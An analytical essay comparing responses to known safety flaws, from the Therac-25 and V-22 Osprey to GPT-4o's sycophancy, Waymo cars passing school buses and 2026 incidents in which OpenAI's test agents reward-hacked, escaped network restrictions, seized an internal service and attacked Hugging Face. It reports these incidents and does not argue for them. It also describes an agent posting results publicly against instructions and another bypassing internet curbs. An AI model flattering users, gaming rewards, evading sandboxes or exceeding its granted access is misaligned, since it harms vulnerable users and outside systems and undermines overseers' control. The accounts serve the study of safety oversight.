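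The NAVAIR review attributes the delay to limited technical solutions, funding priorities and a lack of urgency. The three services also have different missions, priorities and tolerance for risk. Officials told GAO that some fixes needed costly, long-term engineering across fleets of different sizes. Moldafsky adds that funding priorities shifted and that it was hard to free enough aircraft for the work. These problems made it hard to replace hundreds of gearboxes, but they did not prevent anyone from telling pilots about the flaws in the existing ones.

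Earlier reviews of the Osprey in 2001, 2009 and 2017 included no way to check whether anyone carried out their recommendations. The Department of Defense has accepted GAO's five recommendations, but all were still open in July 2026. Nieberg (2026) reports in *Marine Corps says Ospreys are getting a safety-focused overhaul* that a Marine Corps general said at a hearing in February that the service was implementing them.

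Some people think critics exaggerate the Osprey's danger. Laird (2025), in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, argues that the aircraft's long-run record is about average for US military aviation, and that strained maintenance and weaker training are causing accidents across several fleets. The Marine Corps reports that its Ospreys had 2.37 accidents of the most serious class per 100,000 flight hours over the last decade, below the Corps's overall average of 3.3. When GAO also counts the next most serious class, the Osprey does worse than most other aircraft. Both findings can be right if Ospreys have many accidents that are expensive but not disastrous.

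GAO's figures partly support Laird's point about people and training. Of the 242 causes reported for serious Osprey accidents, 138 were human error and 73 were failed equipment, so better parts alone would not make the aircraft safe. But an average accident record would not justify taking 13 years to put an age limit on a part, if the pattern had become clear much earlier.

### The Therac-25's unexplained overdoses

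Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, and 11 hospitals in the United States and Canada used it. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs six massive overdoses that occurred between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of the patients died from their injuries.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam reached a patient without the X-ray equipment in place, the dose could be enormous. AECL's earlier machines had physical safeguards against this, but the Therac-25 relied on software for much of the protection.

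After the first overdose, in Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could have caused it, and AECL said it could not. In July 1985 a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. The machine had stopped several times, indicating that it had given no dose, so the operator kept pressing the key to proceed.

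AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they suspected a small switch that indicated the turntable's position. On 1 August, without mentioning that a patient had been hurt, AECL told its US customers to check the position by eye before each treatment, and to stop if the machine showed the Hamilton error message with an incorrect dose.

AECL then modified the switch mechanism and told hospitals they could return to normal procedures. It claimed that the change had made the system at least 100,000 times safer. Yet it told the FDA that it could not be certain what had caused the accident. Leveson and Turner think the cause was probably a software error.

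In February 1986 AECL assured a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that its machine could not have caused a patient's unusual burns, and that there had been no similar injuries. The following month a patient in Tyler, Texas, also received a massive overdose. Engineers spent a day testing the machine without reproducing the fault, and AECL suggested that the hospital might have an electrical problem. The hospital found none and resumed using the machine on 7 April. Four days later the machine overdosed another patient.

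The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault. If somebody selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, part of the software could miss the change. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until Hager told them to type quickly. Their earlier tests, which found no fault, had not matched how an experienced operator used the machine.

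AECL now had an interim fix that worked against this particular fault. On 15 April, nearly nine months after the Hamilton accident, it told hospitals to remove the key that operators used to move back through the entries, and to tape the switch open. This cost almost nothing, though it caused some inconvenience. The FDA objected that AECL's letter did not explain the defect or the danger.

On 2 May the FDA declared the machine defective and asked for a plan to correct it. Hospitals kept treating patients while AECL and the regulator exchanged drafts of the plan. In January 1987 a different software fault caused another overdose in Yakima. On 10 February the FDA had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment, and the Canadian regulator did the same. The Yakima patient died in April. AECL's final plan included physical safeguards that did not depend on the software.

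Hager's demonstration forced AECL to accept that the software was at fault, but the machine stayed in routine use until another overdose. A hospital in Texas found the cause because its physicist kept trying and its operator remembered what she had typed, although AECL had reports from several hospitals and knew the software much better.

### How a false number delays a response

A false estimate of a risk can be worse than none, because the owner may not realise that information is missing and may stop looking for it, or withdraw a precaution that is still needed.

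Suppose a turntable error injures one patient in every 10,000 treatments, each injury costs $1 million, and visually checking the turntable costs $1 in staff time. If the check always catches the error, it prevents $100 of expected harm per treatment and is worth doing. If a repair really makes the machine 100,000 times safer, the check prevents only a tenth of a cent of expected harm per treatment, and the hospital should drop it.

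But AECL's factor could be right only if the switch had caused the accident. Suppose the company was 90% sure it had. There was then a 10% chance that the repair had not changed the risk at all, so on average the remaining risk was about a tenth of the original, and the $1 check would still have prevented about $10 of harm. Even if AECL had been 99% sure, it could have claimed only about a 100-fold improvement. The quality of the new switch hardly matters, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the diagnosis was wrong.

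The false factor also made new evidence easier to dismiss. Suppose a doctor before the repair would have thought there was a one-in-five chance the machine had caused a patient's strange burn. Someone who believed the machine was now 100,000 times safer would put the chance at about one in 400,000. They could then sensibly blame almost anything else, even after several such burns.

AECL had used doubtful figures before. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for the number. Boeing and the FAA made a similar mistake about the MD-11's bearings.

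Nobody can prove that AECL would have acted sooner without these figures. The figures may have reflected the company's confidence as much as they created it, and AECL also gave Yakima technical reasons. But the hospitals could not check such a claim, and after the modification they no longer had AECL's instruction to look at the turntable.

The military made a more modest claim about the Osprey, that replacing the clutch part at 800 hours would reduce the odds of a hard clutch engagement by 99%, but it did not explain the figure. The fleet had 15 events in its first 700,000 or so flight hours, an average of about one per 47,000 hours, so a 99% reduction would mean one per 4.7 million. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 14 million hours without an event, 20 times as many as the fleet had flown. About 140,000 hours without an event would be enough to show that the rate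 had fallen below the old average.

An unproven figure is less harmful when the precaution stays in place. The services kept the age limit on the V-22's clutch part, and by late 2025 the programme was testing a redesigned version of the part.

### Who knew, who paid and who could act

| | Patriot | V-22 Osprey | Therac-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the data | The Project Office knew the rate of drift; crews knew the running time | The manufacturer and programme office knew of the gear failures; pilots did not | AECL received reports from several hospitals and told others there had been none |
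| Who bore the cost of acting | Crews, through a minute or so out of action | The three services, through money and lost flying | AECL for repairs; hospitals for lost treatment time |
| Who could order it | Army commanders | NAVAIR and the three services | AECL and the regulators; a hospital could stop its own machine |
| Who was in danger | Soldiers and civilians near the target | Crews and passengers | Patients |

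The 90 seconds needed for a restart cannot explain the delay in restarting the Patriot, because everyone involved would gladly have given up that time to avoid losing the system for days. The Army's officials lacked a figure for exposure and did not realise they needed one, so a larger budget or a stricter deadline for the software would not necessarily have helped.

Cost explains much more about the Osprey's gearboxes. Grounding aircraft or buying new parts would have taken money and flying time that each service wanted for something else, and a fleet-wide solution required all three services to agree on priorities. They did act together on the clutch limit, but only after the fault had killed five people.

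Like the manufacturer in the recall model, AECL had a commercial reason to doubt that its machine was at fault. Leveson and Turner's evidence is also consistent with sincere overconfidence, since the company's engineers had tested the machine and seen nothing wrong. Whatever AECL's motives, an independent body that received every hospital's reports could have noticed that the injuries were similar. US hospitals did not have to report such accidents to the FDA at the time.

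In all of these cases, the people using the machine could have taken some precaution if they had known more. A Patriot crew could have restarted its computer, Osprey pilots could have landed sooner after a gearbox warning, and a hospital could have stopped treating patients with the Therac-25. But more warnings would not always have helped. At one clinic, the Therac-25 interrupted treatment with dose-rate faults about 40 times on some days, and operators had learned to press a key to continue. They needed to know that the machine could report an underdose after delivering a large overdose.

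## AI products in public use: chatbots and driverless cars

OpenAI and Waymo can change every copy of their products within days. OpenAI runs the chatbot ChatGPT on its own computers, and Waymo, a driverless taxi company and subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns its cars and sends them new software. But each company must first decide that a flaw is worth acting on, and in 2025 both received warnings about harm that nobody had measured.

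### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, so it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports. In one, a person told ChatGPT that they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them.

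OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them on several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. The new signal and the other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

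Flattery was already a known flaw in chatbots. Georgetown Law cites 2023 research by Anthropic in which models of human preference often scored well-written flattery above more accurate answers. OpenAI's written rules barred its models from being sycophantic, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But none of its pre-launch tests measured flattery, so nobody could say how often the new version would flatter users or how much harm that would cause.

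Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. The automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, but later said this was the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Willison (2025) thought it was the company's biggest mistake.

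A larger user trial would not have helped, because flattery can raise the approval that the trial measured. Suppose an update has a 10% chance of being too flattering, and that users like an update that is too flattering in 90% of trials and a sound one in 60%. After a favourable trial, the chance that the update is too flattering rises to about 14%. The result is some evidence that people enjoy the update, but no reassurance that it isn't too flattering.

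### Why the reversal was quicker than the decision to wait

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems.

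The first mitigation took less than a day if counted from Sunday, and at least three days if counted from the testers' remarks, which OpenAI does not date. The earlier date fits the definition of an awareness date better, because the testers were working for the company. But a remark that something feels off is weak evidence, and a company that held back every update because of one would release very few.

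Conditions favoured a quick reversal. The flaw was visible to anyone who used ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI also still had an earlier version, and returning to it meant giving up little more than a modest update that the company hadn't announced.

However, OpenAI already had a usable earlier version and an easy way to measure the flaw within its means before the launch, so these can't explain why it acted on Monday but not on Thursday. Keeping the old version on Thursday would have been easier than restoring it on Monday, and someone could have written a test for flattery while the old version stayed in use. The evidence from real use did change over the weekend, and much of it was public. The feedback and the embarrassment arrived together, so outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

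OpenAI may have been more tempted to launch the new model because it could easily restore the old one, though a rollback would not reverse what people had already done on the new model's advice.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, try an optional early-access phase and explain its updates better. It also promised to block a launch if rough measurements or testers' impressions raised concerns about deception, personality or other behaviour, even when user trials looked good. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and arranged no independent check of them.

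OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a safety report from August 2025, is evidence that the company kept the first promise. It reports a sycophancy test in which GPT-5's main chat model did nearly three times as well as the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI ran the test itself, and a good score doesn't show how it would respond to a bad one. The promise to act on testers' impressions is much harder to check, because the public rarely hears about updates that a company holds back.

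### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

The rollback did not deal with the problem of ChatGPT drawing people into delusions. Georgetown Law's July 2025 brief describes cases reported by the New York Times. One man came to suspect that he was living in a false reality, and the chatbot told him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was working to understand and reduce the ways ChatGPT might reinforce harmful behaviour.

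On 26 August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then give an answer that broke its rules after many more messages. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time" but gave no date. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the company's leaders had received puzzling emails in March from people about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT, and that the chief executive asked staff to look into them. The emails were a sign of trouble but did not establish that conversation length was the cause.

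Also on 26 August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking over months of conversation and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

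On 27 October, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of crisis. It estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

| Before the estimates | With or after the estimates |
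|---|---|
| August: reminders to take a break during long sessions | October: a commitment to test future models for emotional reliance and more kinds of mental health emergency |
| September: parental controls, and the first trials of sending sensitive conversations to a more careful model | January 2026: software that estimates whether a user is under 18 |
| Early October: a model update meant to recognise distress better | February 2026: GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT |

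OpenAI thus took several measures before it published any numbers, although it may have had internal estimates earlier. The numbers also leave most of the risk unknown, because they show how many people in danger were using ChatGPT, but not how often it failed them or how often a failure led to harm. OpenAI said its new model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations, but it measured this on deliberately difficult cases, so this result doesn't give the failure rate in ordinary use.

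The company could not fix this flaw with a rollback, as it had with the April update, because it had no earlier version known to be free of the flaw. It could have limited the length of conversations. Microsoft did this with its Bing chatbot in February 2023, allowing only five exchanges per session after finding that long sessions could confuse the model, but it began to relax the limit within days. Such a limit also interrupts harmless work, and a person in crisis can get around it by starting a new conversation.

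Customer pressure can slow a company's response to a known flaw as well as speed it up. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, then restored it for paying customers within days because many complained. Some of the people most attached to a flattering model may be among those it could harm.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop sign is extended. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus, then drove around it while students were getting off. NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, opened an investigation in October after the media broadcast a video of the incident. CNA's *US probes Alphabet unit Waymo robotaxis over school bus safety* reports that Waymo said the lights and stop sign were not visible from the angle at which the car approached. Because the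 fleet was driving two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives a more specific cause. The cars had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting behind or beside a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and should move on.

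Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September. In October its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events, and on 30 October a safety committee ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule. The committee began analysing the comparative risk at the same time, so Waymo decided on the fix before it had finished measuring the risk. The new software reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, 44 to 56 days after the first event.

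On 10 December, 79 days after the first event, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles that already had the fix. The car makers that Astvansh and colleagues studied took an average of 282 days to issue a recall after becoming aware of a problem. It probably helped that the cause was clear and that Waymo controlled its fleet directly.

Waymo reported that the behaviour appeared only with the August release, so rolling back to the earlier software, as Airbus did with the A320, might have reduced the danger sooner. The report doesn't discuss this option. The older software may have lacked other improvements, and Waymo first had to work out that the release had caused the behaviour.

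### The request to suspend service

The school district in Austin, Texas, did not want to rely on the fix alone. It counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, in its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a Waymo car passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place.

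The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. This temporary pause would have been easy to reverse, but it would have closed the service for more than eight hours each school day, including both rush hours.

Waymo refused to stop operating at those times. The district's police chief said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). On 24 November, NHTSA asked in an email whether Waymo had since stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

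Waymo's chief safety officer said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the company's cars met school buses thousands of times a week across the country, that no collision had occurred in the events in question, and that the cars performed better around buses than human drivers. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the company also claimed five times fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. If these figures are right, a suspension could do harm by sending passengers back to human drivers.

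The argument is reasonable for general driving, but the claim about school buses needs a comparison that Waymo had not published. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that drivers illegally passed the district's buses a little over 7,000 times a year. Over a 36-week school year, that is about 195 times a week, and Waymo's 1.5 a week were about 0.8% of them. Waymo cars therefore did better than other drivers only if they made up more than 0.8% of the vehicles that met stopped buses. On 3 December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped bus, which is the figure needed for the comparison.

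The absence of collisions was also weak evidence of safety. Suppose the suspension would have cost $20,000 a school day and prevented 0.3 violations a day, or about $67,000 per violation prevented. If hitting a child counts as a $10 million loss, the suspension is worthwhile when more than one violation in 150 would result in a child being hit. By the rule of three, ruling out such a rate would take about 450 violations without a collision, and the district had counted 19. Waymo's cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus, so the true rate may have been far lower, but the record in Austin could not establish that.

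The district's demand might have made the suspension permanent, because no operator can guarantee that its cars will never break a traffic law. The parties could instead have agreed to resume service after a set number of weeks of supervised tests in which the cars passed no stopped buses.

Waymo has restricted its service in other circumstances. In 2026 it found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. Every affected car had these changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA (2026). Floods are occasional, whereas suspending service in school hours would have kept Waymo's cars off the road during its busiest periods for an indefinite time. This fits the idea that cost influenced the decision not to suspend service, but it doesn't prove it, because the dangers are also very different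 and floods can make a car lose control.

### Violations after the fix

Some of the five November violations may have involved cars that did not yet have the new software, because Waymo did not finish distributing it until 17 November. That cannot explain a violation on 1 December. The police chief said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025) that the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed.

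In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, the district's transport director told School Transportation News. By March the district had issued 25 tickets, and Waymo had paid them all on time, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Federal investigators added a 25 March violation to their inquiry, Audacy reports.

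The recall did not address the cause of a violation on 12 January. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and asked a remote human assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Waymo's fix kept a car from moving to get out of a bus's way, which does not help if a person wrongly tells the car that the bus has no active signals. Like the pilots of the 737 MAX, the assistant was a backup that could fail. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which gives some support to Waymo's comparison with human drivers.

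In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The timing is a serious sign that the fix was incomplete, but NHTSA has not yet found it inadequate, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause.

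Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Between 20 November and the end of March, the district had recorded roughly one violation every two or three weeks. At that rate, there would have been about eight more in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November. If Waymo's claim is accurate and the district kept checking as carefully as before, the cars have improved considerably. However, the citation count excludes any incident that no camera or officer caught.

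### Who could measure, reverse and press

| | GPT-4o's flattery | Long conversations | School buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement at the time of the first response | No launch test for flattery; user approval was misleading | No published estimate of how many users were in crisis | Cameras counted violations, but exposure and the chance of injury were unknown outside Waymo |
| Reversibility | Rollback in about a day | No earlier version known to be free of the flaw | Waymo could change service hours daily; the report doesn't discuss a rollback |
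| Pressure to act | Users, in public | Families, journalists and the courts | The school district, NHTSA and the NTSB |

The school bus flaw was the easiest to count, yet it led to the longest dispute. A video of a car passing a bus shows whether the car broke the law, but not how likely it was to hit a child, and the two sides disagreed about that likelihood. OpenAI had much less data on flattery when it reversed the update, but it needed less because it could easily restore the old version.

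The district could issue tickets but had no evident power to stop the service. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an article on a small news blog, puts the fine at $300, so 25 tickets would have cost Waymo $7,500. A fine that small gives a company little financial reason to suspend service for a third of each school day. NHTSA could impose much larger penalties and seek a recall, which makes its questions harder to ignore, but it took almost a year after the fix to open an inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

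### Gaps in the companies' accounts

OpenAI was unusually open about its mistake, but it did not say who approved the launch, how many testers raised concerns or how strongly. Georgetown Law also asks whether the company told affected users that the advice they had received might be unsafe. Its brief quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. In its own account, OpenAI attributes the flaw to changes in training and mentions the system prompt only as part of the fix. If the original prompt contributed, the flaw may have been easier to prevent than that account suggests.

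In its recall report, Waymo does not mention that the district asked it to suspend service, or that it refused. It links 12 citations to the software fault, but the district had counted 19 violations by 20 November, so at least seven had another cause or were missing from Waymo's count for some other reason. Waymo also says that it found the first event through its own monitoring and that nobody issued a citation for it, so the company may know of many more incidents than the public does. NHTSA asked for the full number, but Bot Mutiny reports that the regulator's public filing marks the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential.

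## AI agents in 2026: warnings, incidents and pauses

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps, such as running code or looking things up online. An agent under test can reach outside systems because testers give it a computer with some network connections and often switch off its usual safeguards to see how much it can do.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later paused some of its training, and Anthropic did the same after finding similar incidents of its own. OpenAI began shutting down the tests six days after the attack ended. But some of its staff had seen warning signs in May, and others had told executives months earlier that the company wasn't watching its models closely enough.

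### The employees' emails

The New York Times reported those earlier warnings in an article that Business Standard published as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no security measures.

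Both employees spoke anonymously because OpenAI had not authorised them to talk to the press. The reporters saw messages, which is good evidence that the employees warned executives. But outsiders can't tell how specific the emails were, or how many other warnings the executives received that month. The Straits Times carried the same article with an AI-generated summary, which only outlines OpenAI's reply that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

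OpenAI answered similar complaints more fully in a later Reuters report, published by The Indian Express. Five people said that staff had warned OpenAI's leaders about weak security since before the launch of ChatGPT, and that some came to think management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Spokesperson Elana Widmann replied that OpenAI invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively".

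Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that competition was so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". David Robinson, a safety transparency lead who also left, argued that OpenAI fixes problems only when they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. These named critics' comments are consistent with the anonymous accounts but don't confirm what the executives wrote.

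OpenAI itself provided the best support for the employees' concern. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, acknowledged that the company's monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI later said that its new monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

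The employees were warning that the company might fail to notice a failure mode, rather than reporting a particular one. An executive could not have had the risk measured before paying for monitoring, because only monitoring could measure it.

Monitoring is expensive, though. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. A hypothetical company that spends $5 million a month on computing for its tests would therefore pay another $1 million a month for monitoring. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to experts, the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. If an incident costs $15 million and monitoring always prevents it, monitoring breaks even when the chance of an incident is about 7% a month. If monitoring prevents only half of incidents,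 the break-even chance is about 13%. Including the cost of several weeks of delayed training would make both figures much lower. With even a rough calculation like this, the executives would have known how likely an incident had to be before monitoring was worth its cost.

### A pause before the attack

OpenAI did act on smaller signals in another part of the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model in limited internal use that was designed to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case it was told to post its results only to OpenAI's internal chat system, but it posted them on a public website instead. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but outsiders had already seen the method and went on to use it.

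OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over longer sessions, and added a monitor that could halt a session and alert the user. Engineers then replayed a small set of the earlier episodes. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

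OpenAI paused the model although nobody had estimated how often it would break a rule or how much harm it might do. The pause probably caused little disruption, since the model was not yet a product and no customers lost a service. The company hasn't said when it first noticed the behaviour or how long the pause lasted, so the response time is unknown.

In this account, published on 20 July, OpenAI wrote that access had resumed several weeks earlier. The restart therefore came around the time that responders elsewhere in the company were deciding whether to stop a different set of agents.

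### What OpenAI knew before July

OpenAI gives the dates in the technical report on the attack that it published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no response |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test of hacking ability, whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
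| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | They resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Nobody noticed the attack on Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 19 July | A new alert pointed to the same kind of test | They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
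| 20 July | Evidence connected OpenAI's agents with the attack, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July | They told Hugging Face and cut off network access |
| 21 July | The connection was clear enough to announce | OpenAI disclosed the incident |

The response took hours if measured from the 19 July alert, 22 days from the 27 June alert, and 54 days from 26 May. The May date best fits the definition of an awareness date, because the team that saw the behaviour worked for OpenAI. The rebuild of 5 July also counts as an interim mitigation, and it came eight days after the June alert. But it closed the routes the agents had already used, and by 8 July they had reached the internet again.

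OpenAI's responders repaired a piece of software, but the agents still tended to look for another way in. The maker of the Therac-25 made a similar mistake when it modified a suspect switch and told hospitals to return to normal operation. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand at the time the significance of agents communicating with each other. It also acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

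The responders had some excuse. Signs of hacking are less alarming during a test of hacking ability, and as far as they knew, no outsider had come to harm. OpenAI could have run the tests with the safeguards it uses in its products, which in later experiments cut the agents' tendency to break into surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. But the test was meant to measure what the models could do without those safeguards. A less disruptive precaution was to stop the runs for a few days in June and ask somebody who studied model behaviour to read the messages.

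The underlying flaw was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its trainers did not intend. OpenAI had published work on the problem a decade earlier. After the attack, the company searched its training records and found that cheating had become more common during the runs that produced the main model involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. OpenAI therefore had the data to measure the worsening trend before July, much as the Patriot Project Office had the figures for the drifting clock, but it didn't analyse the data until after the attack.

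Outsiders have checked only part of this history. OpenAI invited researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research, which works on controlling them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, apart from free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

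Their work concentrated on 7 to 13 July, a limit that Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but relies on OpenAI for what its staff knew in May and June.

### From the attack to the training pause

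The model kept running after one test was stopped. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with that family of research models, and two days later the company stopped training and using the model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found one more version still running and shut it down. The complete shutdown took nine days from the discovery of the link with Hugging Face, even with the whole company mobilised.

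OpenAI also paused a much wider range of research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

The more expensive step was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The pause covered the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI announced it on 18 August, four weeks after disclosing the attack, and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to Forlini, this was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety.

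OpenAI had another reason besides the attack. On 7 August it had concluded that Astra, a model in development, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's written policy on dangerous capabilities. The policy required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told journalists that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent.

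On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run, 38 days after its public disclosure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the restart came once new security requirements were in place, and that some smaller experiments remained on hold. Under the new rules, staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have required the on-call staff in June to have a reason for continuing the test, rather than a reason for stopping it.

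OpenAI also published a test modelled on the attack, which gave models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July, tried to do so in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests. If there were 300, the rule of three would put the upper limit on Astra's failure rate at 1%. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, according to Wijk and colleagues, and a 1% failure rate among 20,000 agents would mean 200 failures. A single agent had started the main message board, which about 1,200 agents came to use.

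### The September pause and the Medicare portal

On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an agent in a training run bypassed a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

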